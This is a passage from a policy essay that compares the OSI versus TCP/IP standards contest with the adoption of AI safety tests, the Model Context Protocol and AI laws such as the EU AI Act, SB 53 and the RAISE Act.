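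Sales figures are less useful here because they are company totals, which don't show how much of the equipment customers bought for TCP/IP. According to *The Business of Internetworking* (2022), an article on the start-ups that sold network equipment, Cisco's sales rose from $649 million in 1993 to $4.1 billion in 1996, and those of its competitor 3Com rose from $723 million to $2.3 billion. This growth fits the article's argument that private firms helped create the network effects by building products and explaining to customers why they should want them.

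### Head start or quality

Noel Chiappa (2013) thought Russell's history of OSI was accurate but too focused on committees. He considered TCP/IP's head start "a really Big Deal", because TCP/IP already had more users no matter when one dates the start of the race. People wanted to communicate, so they joined the network with more people on it, which made it more attractive to the next person. The average user did not care whether OSI's five transport classes duplicated each other or whether the IETF worked better than ISO.

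Maathuis and Smit tested the opposite explanation, that TCP/IP won because it was better. They took their approach from the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, who argue that ownership and contracts can solve many of the problems that other economists blame on network effects. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that past choices limit later ones, but they doubt that markets settle on an inferior technology when buyers know of a better one and can get it. So Maathuis and Smit looked at what experts had written in trade magazines while buyers were still choosing.

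Experts complained that OSI's protocols were slow, its products were late, and its many options caused trouble. A 1987 article estimated that a full conformance test of an OSI transport protocol would need 100 million scenarios. But William Stallings, a well-known writer on networks, judged in 1988 that TCP/IP's programs for file transfer, e-mail and remote access were years behind OSI's. Reviewers also criticised TCP/IP's security, and the Internet later adopted some of OSI's ideas about directories.

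Maathuis and Smit conclude that TCP/IP was better than OSI in many respects, so the contest is not a case of buyers knowingly choosing the worse technology. They add that this does not rule out network effects.

Their evidence cannot fully separate the two explanations. One advantage they credit to TCP/IP is that many people knew how to use it, which they attribute to its large installed base. By Liebowitz and Margolis's own definition, this familiarity should not count as quality, because they compare two technologies as if each had the same market share. In Arthur's formula, it belongs under *bn*, not *a*.

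Maathuis and Smit also give two examples of networks that switched, as evidence that users were not locked in. The first is the ARPANET's move to TCP/IP in 1983. But ARPA forced that move, and the network had only a few hundred hosts. The example shows that a central authority can move a small network, not that millions of users would move by themselves. The second is SURFnet, the Dutch university network, which added a TCP/IP backbone beside its X.25 one in 1992. SURFnet had measured TCP/IP as nearly five times faster when it did not have to run over X.25, so quality clearly mattered. But its users had also been asking for Internet access, as one would expect from a network effect.

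The two explanations probably apply to different stages. In the late 1980s TCP/IP's main advantage was that people could buy it and it worked. The head of EUnet, a European network of Unix users, said in 1989 that TCP/IP was the only usable open protocol suite available. Miles Fidelman (2013), who worked on US military networks, recalls that tenders required both OSI and TCP/IP, but that few suppliers delivered a working OSI product.

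By 1994 the installed base of TCP/IP was itself an obstacle to OSI. NIST wrote that year that the Internet's entrenchment was making the government's OSI policy harder to defend. It thought the outcome might have been different if affordable OSI products had been widely available first. TCP/IP seems to have gained its lead because it worked, and that lead then made it very hard to replace.

This does not explain everything about OSI. Jakobs's *Why Then Did the X.400 E-mail Standard Fail?* found that the usual explanations for standards battles do not account for the failure of OSI's e-mail system. Neither do two popular explanations for the Internet's victory.

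### When the adopter pays and others gain

In Arthur's model, people gain from joining the larger group. The result changes if most of the benefit goes to someone other than the person joining. To see how, suppose two companies are choosing between protocols A and B. The first values A at 2 and B at 1, and the second values A at 1 and B at 2. Each gains another 3 if they choose the same protocol. The first number in each cell is the first company's payoff.

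| | Second company uses A | Second company uses B |
|---|---|---|
| **First company uses A** | 5, 4 | 2, 2 |
| **First company uses B** | 1, 1 | 4, 5 |

If the first company has already installed A, the second gets 4 by following and 2 by holding out, so it follows, as a railway company would adopt the gauge of its neighbour's existing track. If the second company has already installed B, the first follows for the same reason.

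Now suppose two AI developers are each choosing between a thorough safety test that costs 5 and a cheap one that costs 1 but prevents nothing. Each thorough test prevents accidents that would cost the public 10. It also protects the industry's reputation, a benefit worth 3 to each developer, including the one that did not pay for the test.

| | Second developer uses thorough test | Second developer uses cheap test |
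|---|---|---|
| **First developer uses thorough test** | 1, 1 (public gains 20) | −2, 2 (public gains 10) |
| **First developer uses cheap test** | 2, −2 (public gains 10) | −1, −1 (public gains 0) |

The developers are in the same position as the two factories that shared a river. A developer that switches from the thorough test to the cheap one saves 4 and loses 3 whatever the other does, so both switch and end up with −1 instead of 1. They can also get there in steps. Suppose a middling test costs 3 and is worth 1.5 to each developer. Switching to it from the thorough test saves 2 and loses 1.5, and so does switching from it to the cheap test.

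An early lead does not prevent this. Even if a hundred developers already use the thorough test, the next one still has to pay 5 for it. In both games the developers end up making the same choice, so a regulator should not take industry-wide use of a test as a sign that the test is good.

Real developers have more reasons to test than this table includes. They need to know what their models can do, and a serious accident would hurt the company responsible more than its competitors. If a thorough test were worth 5 to the developer that ran it, the developer would have no reason to stop running it. The table describes tests that a company would not run for its own sake, which are the tests where a standard matters most.

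### How much developers gain from a common test

Roberts and Ziosi write that, apart from open-source models, "relatively little technical interoperability is needed between different companies" in AI. This is largely true of the models, since a customer can use one company's chatbot even if it cannot exchange data with another's. It is also largely true of evaluation, because a developer can find out whether its own model helps people write malware without knowing how other developers test for that.

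Someone who believes in convergence could reply that developers gain from a common test in other ways. Regulators in several countries might accept a single report. A business customer could rely on the developer's results instead of repeating the tests. Customers and insurers might also require every supplier to use the same test so they could compare suppliers.

Gains like these would change the second game. Suppose that each developer gets an extra 2 when both use the same test. If both use the thorough test, each gets 3, and a developer that switches alone to the cheap one gets only 2, so both can stay with the thorough test. Any gain above 1, a quarter of what a developer saves by choosing the cheap test, would be enough.

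Unfortunately, the same gain from convergence also protects the cheap test. If both developers use it, each now gets 1, while a developer that switched alone to the thorough test would get −2. A developer loses 1 by leaving the thorough test and 3 by leaving the cheap test, so the cheap test is harder to dislodge. If the gains from convergence were large enough, evaluation would become more like the protocol contest, and the outcome would depend heavily on which test came into use first.

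Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees described low adoption, which suggests that these gains have been small so far, at least for formal standards. In some industries, a few large buyers can make their suppliers get certified, but AI companies sell to almost every sector, so no group of customers has that kind of power. The interviewees thought contract requirements could encourage adoption, but they didn't quantify any of these gains.

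A single report would save the largest developers little, since OpenAI can already use one set of cybersecurity tests for the EU, California and the OECD. Smaller companies would gain more, but some governments might not accept an international standard. Roberts and Ziosi note that Europe is adopting some ISO and IEC standards for the AI Act but found others inadequate.

Insurers could in principle have more influence than ordinary customers. They pay when something goes wrong, so they have a reason to prefer a test that predicts accidents, and they can charge more to a developer that refuses to take it. That would make the thorough test worth more to the developer that pays for it, a benefit missing from the second table. But insurers would need to know which tests predict accidents, and evaluators are still struggling to work that out.

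Evaluators have a clearer reason to converge on common software. When METR moved its tests to Inspect, the British institute's software, other Inspect users could run them more easily. This network effect does not give developers any reason to choose hard tests over easy ones.

### The Model Context Protocol

Protocols that connect AI agents to tools do have network effects. Before the Model Context Protocol (MCP), each pairing of agent and tool might need its own connection, so ten agents and 1,000 tools could require 10,000 connections. If they all support one protocol, 1,010 implementations are enough, and the developer of a new tool can offer it to all ten agents at once.

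Katz and Shapiro describe this as an indirect effect. People who buy a popular computer benefit from its other owners because more owners attract more software. Similarly, agents that use MCP attract tools, and the tools attract more agents. OpenAI's decision in March 2025 to support a competitor's protocol fits this account, because its agents could then use tools that people had written for Anthropic's agents.

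Bucknall and colleagues report that MCP now supports more than 170,000 tools. Agents get access to tools through small programs called servers, and at least 70,000 of these were counted in February 2026. MCP reached that number in 15 months, while the Internet took about six years after the ARPANET switched to TCP/IP to reach as many hosts. The comparison is loose, since a host in 1988 was a whole computer and somebody can write an MCP server in an afternoon. The figures also count the tools and servers available, not how often agents use them.

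Roberts and Ziosi's claim therefore does not hold for agents. MCP may even be locked in already. Bucknall and colleagues think direct competition with it is probably infeasible, partly because the companies that could back an alternative already support MCP. But MCP never faced a rival like OSI. The best-known alternatives, Google's Agent2Agent and IBM's Agent Communication Protocol, are mainly for communication between agents, and Agent2Agent joined the same foundation as MCP in August 2026.

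MCP's success is weak evidence about whether developers will adopt safety tests. A developer that adopted MCP got access to thousands of tools and would have lost customers by refusing. A demanding safety test gives developers no similar incentive.

### The cost of an early winner

The Internet's security was weak because its designers built it for a small community of researchers who mostly trusted each other. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself between computers. Bucknall and colleagues write that the Morris worm disabled over 6,000 machines, about a tenth of the Internet. That share is consistent with Lottor's count of 56,000 hosts the month before. Around the same time Steve Bellovin, a security researcher, published a list of serious flaws in TCP/IP. For example, the protocol could not check whether a packet came from its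 stated source address, so an attacker could impersonate a trusted computer.

Engineers solved many of these problems fairly quickly, but getting people to use the solutions took much longer. The IETF published a standard for encrypting Web traffic, HTTPS, in 2000, but in 2017 half of the most popular websites still did not use it by default. Certificates cost money, setting them up was difficult, and a site's owner lost little by doing without. HTTPS became normal only after a project called Let's Encrypt made certificates cheaper and simpler to get, browsers began to warn people about unencrypted sites, and the US government required encryption on its own sites. DNSSEC, which protects the system that turns names into Internet addresses, dates from 2005, and its adoption rate is still below 10 percent.

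IPv6 has spread just as slowly. It was the IETF's answer to the address shortage that caused the revolt of 1992, and Bucknall and colleagues date its standardisation to 1998. About half of Internet users have it today. Arthur's model explains why. IPv6 has more merit than IPv4 because it has far more addresses, but at first it had almost no users. Because the two versions are incompatible, early adopters had to pay to run both in order to reach everyone else, and they gained very little until others adopted IPv6 too.

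This weakens one of Maathuis and Smit's arguments. In 2003 they cited IPv6 as an example of how later improvements could repair TCP/IP's faults, and noted that the change had been under way since about 2000. The repair was possible, but after more than two decades the move to IPv6 is only half finished. OSI's committees had done more work on security, but products with those features were still only starting to appear in 1994, so OSI would not necessarily have been safer.

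A safety test could similarly become hard to replace. Regulators will want to compare this year's models with last year's, so old scores could become a kind of installed base that would be less useful after a switch to a better test. This lock-in would probably be weaker than IPv4's, because an evaluator can run the old and new tests side by side without waiting for anyone else, and a benchmark stops being useful anyway when models can solve nearly all of it.

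MCP has already had to make compromises for existing users. In March 2025 it added an optional way for agents to get permission to use restricted servers. Many server developers lacked the expertise to set it up properly, and a study of servers that required permission found flaws in 96.6% of those it tested. The November 2025 version recommends a different method but still allows the old one so that older systems keep working.

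A harder case came in April 2026, when OX Security reported that MCP's official software could pass commands from a settings file to the operating system without checking them. One proposed fix would have broken startup for every existing server of this type. Anthropic replied that the behavior was not a flaw in MCP, which assumes the settings are trustworthy, and that application developers were responsible for safeguards.

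The first of Bucknall and colleagues' two main conclusions is that protocols for agents risk a security debt like the Internet's if their designers do not prioritize security early. They argue that the conditions for such a debt are present in MCP, but do not claim to have shown that it already has one. Drawing on the history of HTTPS, they suggest free tools that scan servers for problems, warnings when an agent connects to an unverified server, and having large customers insist on verification. They add that these measures would help only once the specification includes the security features, and that many critical ones are still missing.

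The second conclusion is about who controls the protocol. MCP's two lead maintainers are appointed for life, and only they can propose changes to how it is governed. Eight companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, hold all but one of its foundation's board seats, and the foundation's charter allows at most eight members at their level. At the IETF, by contrast, a committee of ten randomly selected participants appoints many of the leaders, and participants can start a process to remove them.

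Bucknall and colleagues recognise that these two concerns may conflict, because a small group might be able to put security first more easily than a large one. MCP's lead maintainers could change the specification much faster than the IETF could agree on a new version of IP, but they would still have to persuade the operators of tens of thousands of servers to install the new version.

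## Government money, purchasing rules and law

The US government backed both OSI and TCP/IP, although in a common version of the story governments backed OSI and the market chose TCP/IP. The US government paid for TCP/IP, and its 1983 order that contractors switch to it worked. Its 1990 requirement that federal agencies buy OSI failed.

### How public money built up TCP/IP

The Defense Department made TCP/IP compulsory well before most of its computers could run it. In December 1978 a senior official ordered its use on all the department's packet networks that might need to connect to each other. The department repeated the order in 1980 and 1982, according to *A DoD Statement on the NRC Report* (Postel, 1985).

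The department also paid for TCP/IP software. History of Computer Communications' *The Department of Defense* lists contracts with the engineering company BBN and several universities to write it for Unix and for IBM's operating systems. The contract with Berkeley probably mattered most. BBN wrote a first version for Berkeley's edition of Unix in 1981, and Berkeley built TCP/IP into its release of August 1983. Within 18 months, Berkeley had shipped more copies of that release than of all its earlier ones combined. Computer science departments that wanted Berkeley Unix for other reasons got TCP/IP with it.

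*NCP/TCP Transition Plan* (Postel, 1981) gave every ARPANET site until January 1982 to start switching from the old protocol, NCP, to TCP, and until January 1983 to finish. In the meantime, some computers would run both protocols and relay e-mail, files and remote logins between NCP users and TCP users.

Postel roughly estimated the burden on these relays by multiplying the number of computers that had only the old protocol by the number that had only the new one. The product was 356 (178 × 2) in January 1982. It would peak at 3,825 (85 × 45) in September and fall to zero at the end of the year. If the 200 computers had split immediately into two groups of 100, it would have been 10,000. The estimates were lower because most sites were to run both protocols for a while, and a computer that ran both needed no relay.

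Not every site was preparing, so Cerf, Postel and their colleagues turned off the old protocol, NCP, for a full day in mid-1982 and for two more days that autumn. Living Internet's *TCP/IP Internet Protocol* reports that a few sites stayed offline for as long as three months after the deadline of 1 January 1983. Bärwolff (2009), in *NCP to TCP/IP Transition*, argues from the plan and the progress reports that the switch took more than a year and that the January date was only the deadline, though people often describe the switch as happening overnight.

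The National Science Foundation, a civilian agency, then extended TCP/IP to universities in general. In 1985 it hired Dennis Jennings to lead NSFNET, a network linking five supercomputer centres. Living Internet credits Jennings with deciding that NSFNET would serve all kinds of research, act as a backbone for regional networks, and use TCP/IP. A regional network that wanted to use the backbone therefore had a strong reason to run TCP/IP too.

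*History of Computer Communications* concludes that TCP/IP's growth up to 1985 was due to government sponsorship, not market forces. Leiner, Cerf and colleagues (1997), writing as founders of the Internet in *Brief History of the Internet*, also credit government, but as a partner of industry and universities. They call the Internet one of the best examples of what "sustained investment and commitment to research" can do.

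The market had more influence after that. In August 1986, 65 suppliers sent people to a workshop where Dan Lynch, who later ran Interop, had TCP/IP's designers explain their protocols. By 1987 more than 140 suppliers were selling or developing TCP/IP products. A marketing manager at one of them estimated that TCP/IP had five to six times as many customers and suppliers as OSI, even though OSI's promoters had far more money. Buyers did choose TCP/IP in the late 1980s, but public money had paid for much of what they chose.

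### The 1985 advice to give up TCP/IP

By 1983 the US Defense Department required TCP, while the National Bureau of Standards was preparing to make OSI's equivalent, TP-4 (class 4 of its transport protocol), a standard for all federal agencies. They asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to settle the disagreement. Its committee included people from IBM, DEC and Honeywell, as well as Landweber, who later wrote about the contest from the winning side.

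The National Research Council's *Executive Summary of the NRC Report on Transport Protocols* (1985) judged TCP and its OSI counterpart, TP-4, functionally equivalent. TCP was in daily service, and nobody had yet used TP-4 in a large operational system. The committee still recommended that the Department of Defense move towards using only TP-4. It expected the rest of the world to adopt TP-4, which would let manufacturers spread their costs over many more customers. It estimated that buying standard commercial products would save the department 30% to 80%.

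The committee described three ways to proceed:

- Adopt TP-4 at once alongside TCP, and prefer it for new networks. A majority favoured this.
- Announce the intention to adopt TP-4, but commit only after a successful demonstration lasting up to 18 months, and once companies were selling it. A minority favoured this.
- Keep TCP and put off the decision indefinitely. The committee described this option without recommending it.

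The majority was worried about the installed base, as economists would soon call it. The department's investment in TCP networks was due to grow by 50 to 100 percent in the next 18 months, so waiting for the demonstration could leave up to twice as much to convert. This reasoning was sound as long as TP-4 products appeared soon.

Donald Latham, the responsible assistant secretary of defense, was more cautious, replying in April 1985 that TP-4 was not yet available as a proven commercial product. He asked for a transition plan based on the minority's option. Because the products were slow to arrive, the department spent the next few years buying TCP/IP and waiting, which in practice was close to the third option.

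The Department of Defense, TCP/IP's main sponsor, still planned to replace it with OSI. According to History of Computer Communications, Latham wrote in July 1987 that OSI would become a full co-standard with TCP/IP once the government approved its new purchasing profile, and the only mandatory suite two years later.

### What the purchasing rule required

The new profile, the Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile (GOSIP), was a procurement mandate, a rule that government agencies must buy products that meet a given standard. Staff from 19 government organisations began work on it in September 1986. OSI had far too many options for anyone to buy them all, so they chose a subset that included e-mail, file transfer and class 4 transport over datagrams. The government published GOSIP in August 1988 as Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 146, and it became binding on new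 contracts on 15 August 1990.

GOSIP was meant to create a market for OSI products. If the government promised to buy them, the reasoning went, companies would make them and prices would fall. *GOSIP Overview*, a guide that a federal contractor prepared around 1991, described the government as the largest single buyer of networking components and projected that it would spend $22.5 billion on procurement in fiscal 1992. The guide also announced that GOSIP "marks the retirement" of TCP/IP.

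Britain had its own GOSIP by 1988, and Canada, France, Belgium, West Germany, Japan, Australia, Sweden and the Netherlands had profiles or were writing them. In December 1986 the Council of the European Communities decided that public bodies should refer to European and international standards when they ordered information technology. In 1988 seven governments, including those of the United States, Britain and West Germany, formed a group to coordinate their profiles.

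Even so, some countries chose datagrams for their profiles and others chose virtual circuits. Because of the 1982 Tokyo compromise, two governments could each follow their own profile and still be unable to exchange data directly.

### Why agencies could ignore GOSIP

NIST's *Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile (GOSIP)* (1991) required agencies to specify GOSIP when they acquired network products that did the same job as the protocols in the profile. It did not require them to replace products they already owned, or to use the OSI software once they had it. Agencies could also buy other protocols in addition, "for the indefinite future", and the head of an agency could grant a waiver if compliance would harm its mission or cost too much.

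Suppose an agency in 1991 wanted an e-mail system for 200 people. GOSIP required its contracting officer to ask for X.400, OSI's e-mail standard, but the officer could ask for TCP/IP mail as well. A supplier who wanted the contract would offer both. The people the staff wrote to were probably not using X.400, which gave the network administrator a reason to prefer TCP/IP mail. The agency had complied with GOSIP when it signed the contract, so the administrator could install the TCP/IP mail and leave X.400 unused.

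Purvy (2022), in *GOSIP & compliance*, quotes a history of the contest which found that many administrators resisted the policy and kept running TCP/IP, pointing out that the mandate covered only procurement. In the same mailing-list discussion, Cerf (2022) mentions a 1990 Internet document meant to let agencies use TCP/IP indefinitely while OSI matured.

The shortage of products made the rule easier to evade. Mark Laxen, a US Navy lieutenant, studied the problem in his master's thesis, *Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile (GOSIP) Transition Strategy* (1993), three years after GOSIP became binding. He reports that in 1992 the official list of GOSIP products had quadrupled in a year but still had fewer than 20 entries. Only one certified product supported the 1984 version of X.400, and none supported the 1988 version. Many suppliers claimed their products complied, but about half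 failed the tests.

The testing policy made this worse. Federal purchasing rules asked for proof of conformance, but NIST did not require interoperability tests. Manufacturers found conformance testing expensive and difficult, and many preferred to go straight to interoperability testing. A register listed 62 products from 17 companies that had passed interoperability tests. These OSI products worked together, but most lacked the conformance certificate that a careful contracting officer needed.

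Laxen thought the shortage of OSI products perpetuated itself. Agencies bought few because few were available, they cost more, and they did not work with existing systems. Suppliers sold little, so they developed little. Contracting officers then used their freedom to specify a second protocol, which further reduced demand for OSI. Laxen also complained that GOSIP came with almost no guidance on moving from an old network to a new one, and he blamed the OSI committees, which had deliberately avoided any reference to other technology.

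Plentiful but informal evidence suggests that agencies bought OSI software and left it unused. In 1994 the trade publication Tech Monitor cited observers who said that most of the OSI technology bought under the rule "was simply left in its wrapping". Andrew Malis, who had worked at BBN, remembered writing a plan to move a military network to OSI, and was sure the plan "just went on a shelf somewhere" once it had met the requirement. Ricker (2022) repeats an account from a friend in the field, of offices that ordered TCP/IP off the shelf and called it an "interim" solution until Congress found money for OSI. None of these people gives a count of unused copies, and some of them never liked OSI, but they worked in different places and remember much the same thing.

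European buyers seem to have behaved similarly. Crocker, who managed engineers at a company that sold both kinds of software in the late 1980s, recalls that people argued hardest for ISO's protocols in Europe, which was also a major source of the company's TCP/IP revenue (Crocker, 2022).

Unused software also did nothing to enlarge OSI's installed base. If agencies bought 1,000 copies of an OSI program and installed only 100, the supplier was paid for all of them, but the next user could write to only 100 people. GOSIP subsidised manufacturers to some extent but added little to the network effect that might have made OSI attractive.

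The US government's two mandates differed on almost everything that mattered:

| | ARPANET switch, 1983 | GOSIP, 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| What the order covered | Use of the network | Purchases |
| Software available at the deadline | Working programs for several kinds of computer, many written with public money | Few certified products, even two years later |
| Help with the change | Relays and a dated plan | Very little guidance |
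| Penalty for ignoring it | Disconnection | None for leaving the software unused |
| Size of the task | About 250 computers | All federal agencies |

The last row seriously weakens the case that GOSIP's designers should have mandated use. ARPA owned the network and paid most of the people on it. No official in 1990 could have turned off every federal network that did not run OSI, and trying would have been reckless because so few OSI products were available.

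Agencies mainly used proprietary systems, rather than TCP/IP, in place of OSI. Laxen cites an estimate that proprietary systems from IBM, DEC, Novell and Apple made up 85% of the installed base, with TCP/IP expected to reach 21% by 1994. GOSIP failed to displace either the proprietary systems or TCP/IP.

Government purchasing power, which Faveri, Shank and colleagues credit for IP's victory, helped IP in the 1970s and early 1980s, when the Defense Department bought the programs and ran the network. By 1990 the government was formally using its purchasing power to support OSI, but OSI still lost.

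### The panel of 1994 and the end of the requirement

In September 1993 NIST set up the Federal Internetworking Requirements Panel to reconsider the policy. NIST conceded in its announcement that OSI had fewer commercial products than the Internet's protocols did. Officially, the White House budget office requested the review. Cerf believes he also asked NIST for one in 1992, as president of the Internet Society, but he has found no letter to confirm it and warns that he may be misremembering.

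The panel's nine members came from federal agencies, including the Defense Department, the Treasury and the National Science Foundation. They met eight times in three months and published a draft in January 1994. Milo Medin, one of the two members from NASA, summarised the 81 comments on the draft for the IETF that March. American organisations favoured the draft by two to one, foreign organisations opposed it by three to one, and most standards organisations were strongly negative. Only a few federal agencies commented, although the policy governed their networks.

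The panel concluded that no single family of protocols met all of the government's needs. According to NIST's *Availability of Report of the Federal Internetworking Requirements Panel* (1994), it advised agencies to choose for themselves, considering who they needed to communicate with, what they already had, the cost, the products on sale, and whether a protocol was a recognised standard. Medin's slides describe the philosophy as giving agencies more discretion but holding them "accountable for end effects, not check off items".

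It also changed the status of the IETF. In *Not Just GOSIP Anymore*, Bradner (1994) was most pleased that the draft would treat the IETF's standards as open, voluntary and international, on an equal basis with ISO's. Until then, managers who followed official policy had reason to regard TCP/IP as second-class, however well it worked. Bradner helped run the IETF, so he was hardly neutral, but formal policy did now accept a standard because of its open process and its use, without requiring ISO's approval.

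NIST proposed new rules in September 1994. Medin (1994), in *Proposed NIST changes to FIPS 146 and 179*, welcomed wording that applied them to the acquisition "and use" of network products. GOSIP had covered only acquisition, and the new wording would have closed that gap, at least formally. But the corresponding clause of the final version, in NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publications (FIPS) 146-2* (1995), again mentions only acquisition.

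The final version, published on 15 May 1995, removed the requirement to specify GOSIP, though agencies could still buy OSI products. NIST "strongly encouraged" them to buy products that had passed interoperability tests or otherwise met their interoperability needs, and it made conformance testing voluntary.

The US government has been wary of mandating technical standards ever since. A 1995 law directs federal agencies to use standards from voluntary industry bodies where they can. NIST withdrew what remained of the GOSIP standard in 1998. According to its catalogue of *Federal Information Processing Standards Publications*, the government no longer needs to mandate standards that duplicate industry standards. NIST's drafts on AI evaluation are voluntary, consistent with this policy.

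### The legal force of AI standards in Europe

Unlike a purchasing rule, a condition of market access applies to the seller, who may not offer a product to any customer unless it meets certain requirements. The EU's AI Act is the main example for frontier AI.

The Act gives standards legal force indirectly. It sets out requirements in general terms, and European standards bodies write the technical detail. If a company follows a harmonised standard whose reference the Commission has published, the authorities must presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This is called a presumption of conformity. The standard is legally optional, but a company that uses another method has to prove that the method meets the requirements, which can be expensive.

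The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most of its rules on high-risk systems. In November 2025, after delays in the standards committees, the Commission proposed moving that date to December 2027 at the latest, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. This leaves some time before most companies need EN 18286, the first harmonised standard. The legislators avoided GOSIP's mistake of enforcing a rule before people could comply with it, but only by postponing the protection the rule was supposed to provide.

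Developers of general-purpose models, including frontier models, have had duties under the EU AI Act since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before those duties began. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market.

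The Code of Practice stands in for a harmonised standard for these models until one exists. A developer that signs can rely on the Code to show that it complies with the Act, though signing does not create a full presumption of conformity. Signing is voluntary. Meta refused, but it must still comply with the Act and show the Commission by other means that it does.

### State laws and the White House Accord

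In the United States the binding rules come from the states. California's SB 53 carries civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It imposes similar duties, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, and carries penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

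These laws tie market access to compliance less strictly than the AI Act does. SB 53 gives California no power to approve a model before release or to withdraw it afterwards. The penalties are also small for large developers. A developer with annual revenue of $50 billion could face an EU fine of $1.5 billion, but the maximum Californian penalty for one violation would equal about ten minutes of its revenue. It may well worry more about bad publicity and the threat of stricter laws than about the penalty.

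The Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and others describes an "evidence dilemma": a government that acts too early may entrench a policy that doesn't work, and one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. GOSIP was an early commitment to particular protocols. California's legislators also acted early when they passed SB 53, but they required companies to disclose evidence without prescribing a test. SB 53 therefore cannot commit anyone to a test that turns out to be useless, but it also does little to bring about a common one. The Carnegie report says that California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

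The federal government has relied on a pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *What's In A Name?*, by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes the accord as a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

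The companies are to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so an auditor may have to agree on the scope of the work without knowing what it should check. This may do no harm if the standards arrive on time and the contracts can change, but GOSIP gives reason for caution. Three years after its purchasing rule took effect, NIST's scheme still could not certify some of the components the rule required. Setting a deadline also will not give evaluators settled methods for measuring some of the most serious risks, which Cotra has argued they lack.

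### Which rules a developer could leave in the wrapping

GOSIP was easy to ignore because signing a contract was enough to comply with it. An AI rule could have the same weakness if developers can comply without changing how they test or release their models.

| Rule | Kind of rule | What counts as compliance | Consequence of refusing | How a developer could comply without much effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
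| EU AI Act | Condition of market access | Assessing and reducing serious risks, and documenting it | Large fines; withdrawal of the model | Choose tests that are unlikely to find problems |
| EU Code of Practice | Optional route to compliance | Following the Code's commitments | Having to prove compliance another way | Follow the procedures without letting them affect decisions |
| SB 53 | State law with penalties | Publishing a framework and following it | Up to $1 million per violation | Write a vague framework |
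| RAISE Act | State law with penalties, from January 2027 | Similar, with faster incident reports | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Write a vague framework |
| White House Accord | Voluntary pledge | Forming a safety team and hiring an auditor | Embarrassment, and perhaps official displeasure | Give the auditor little access |

The Accord would be the easiest for a developer to ignore because it carries no fine. If one of the six companies hired no auditor, it would break a promise to the president, which might hurt a business that needs federal contracts and goodwill. A company could also keep the promise in form only, by hiring an auditor and letting it see very little. This would be the closest parallel to an agency that bought OSI and never installed it. The minimum standards could prevent this if they specify what auditors must be able to see.

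SB 53 is harder to ignore than GOSIP was because it legally requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish, whereas agencies could buy OSI software and leave it unused without breaking the law. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was possible only because of this requirement. But each developer writes its own framework, so it can reduce its obligations by promising less, which agencies could not do under GOSIP because they could not rewrite the profile.

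The AI Act would be the hardest of these rules to ignore, because the AI Office can ask a developer for its evaluations and its reasons for releasing a model. Under GOSIP, NIST collected copies of waivers, but nobody had to visit agencies to check which protocol their computers ran. A developer could still escape the Act by keeping a model out of Europe. It might also run every kind of test the Code calls for but choose weak ones, which the AI Office could detect only if its staff understood the tests well.

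The table lacks a purchasing rule. A July 2025 presidential order required US agencies to buy only language models that meet its principles of truthfulness and ideological neutrality, but those principles have little to do with dangerous capabilities. A government could refuse to buy any model without published results from a specified set of safety tests.

Such a rule might work better than GOSIP did. An agency could buy OSI software and still use TCP/IP, because the two were separate products. A safety test happens before the sale and its result applies to every copy of the model, so an agency cannot buy it and leave it unused. The government would also need to persuade only the handful of companies that make frontier models, rather than thousands of network administrators.

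A federal purchasing rule that required AI tests would have its own weaknesses. A developer could build a separate version for government customers and test only that, or decide that federal sales were not worth the trouble. The rule would also have to name particular tests. If officials chose them before evaluators knew which ones predicted harm, agencies would again be asking suppliers for certificates that gave them little information about how the product would behave in use.

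## Rivalry between states

Purchasing rules and AI laws apply only to companies that want to sell to a particular government or in its territory. A standard can become worldwide only if several governments accept it, or at least don't block it. Most governments had backed OSI, but they accepted TCP/IP within a few years, without a treaty.

### What governments wanted from OSI

European governments hoped OSI would weaken IBM, which dominated the European computer market. A ministry that had built its network on IBM's proprietary design had to keep buying from IBM. A public standard would let it add computers from Bull in France or Siemens in West Germany. In 1978 two French officials, Simon Nora and Alain Minc, warned their president that IBM was moving into telecommunications, and they recommended common network standards as a defence.

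Most of the telephone authorities belonged to the same governments, but they wanted to protect their revenue. An authority could charge for keeping packets in order if it ran virtual circuits, but not if it carried only datagrams. Because OSI included both designs, an industry ministry and a telephone authority could support it for conflicting reasons. OSI therefore had broad support in Europe, but its supporters there never settled on one design.

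The US government had less to fear from IBM than European governments did. The Commerce Department, which ran the National Bureau of Standards, promoted OSI because it expected the rest of the world to buy OSI products, and American manufacturers would gain from making one product for every market. The Defense Department had paid for TCP/IP but planned to replace it with OSI. By 1988, the United States and the main European governments all officially supported OSI.

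### How European research networks moved to TCP/IP

In 1986 Europe's research networks formed an association, RARE, largely to build OSI services. Many of the networks' users wanted to reach colleagues in the United States, and some operators were already running TCP/IP. In May 1989 a group of these operators met in Amsterdam and started RIPE, a forum for coordinating their networks.

JANET, which connected British universities, had planned to move from its own protocols to OSI. It began a trial of TCP/IP in March 1991, and within eight months its TCP/IP traffic had overtaken its X.25 traffic. In 1992 RIPE opened an office to hand out Internet addresses in Europe, and RARE, the association that had promoted OSI, provided the office's legal framework.

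Governments could tolerate this because the choice of protocol had little effect on their security. TCP/IP's specifications were public, so a French company could build equipment from them without American permission. An army could encrypt its messages whichever protocol carried them. The US Defense Department evidently agreed, since it spent years planning to replace its own protocols with a standard written largely by foreigners.

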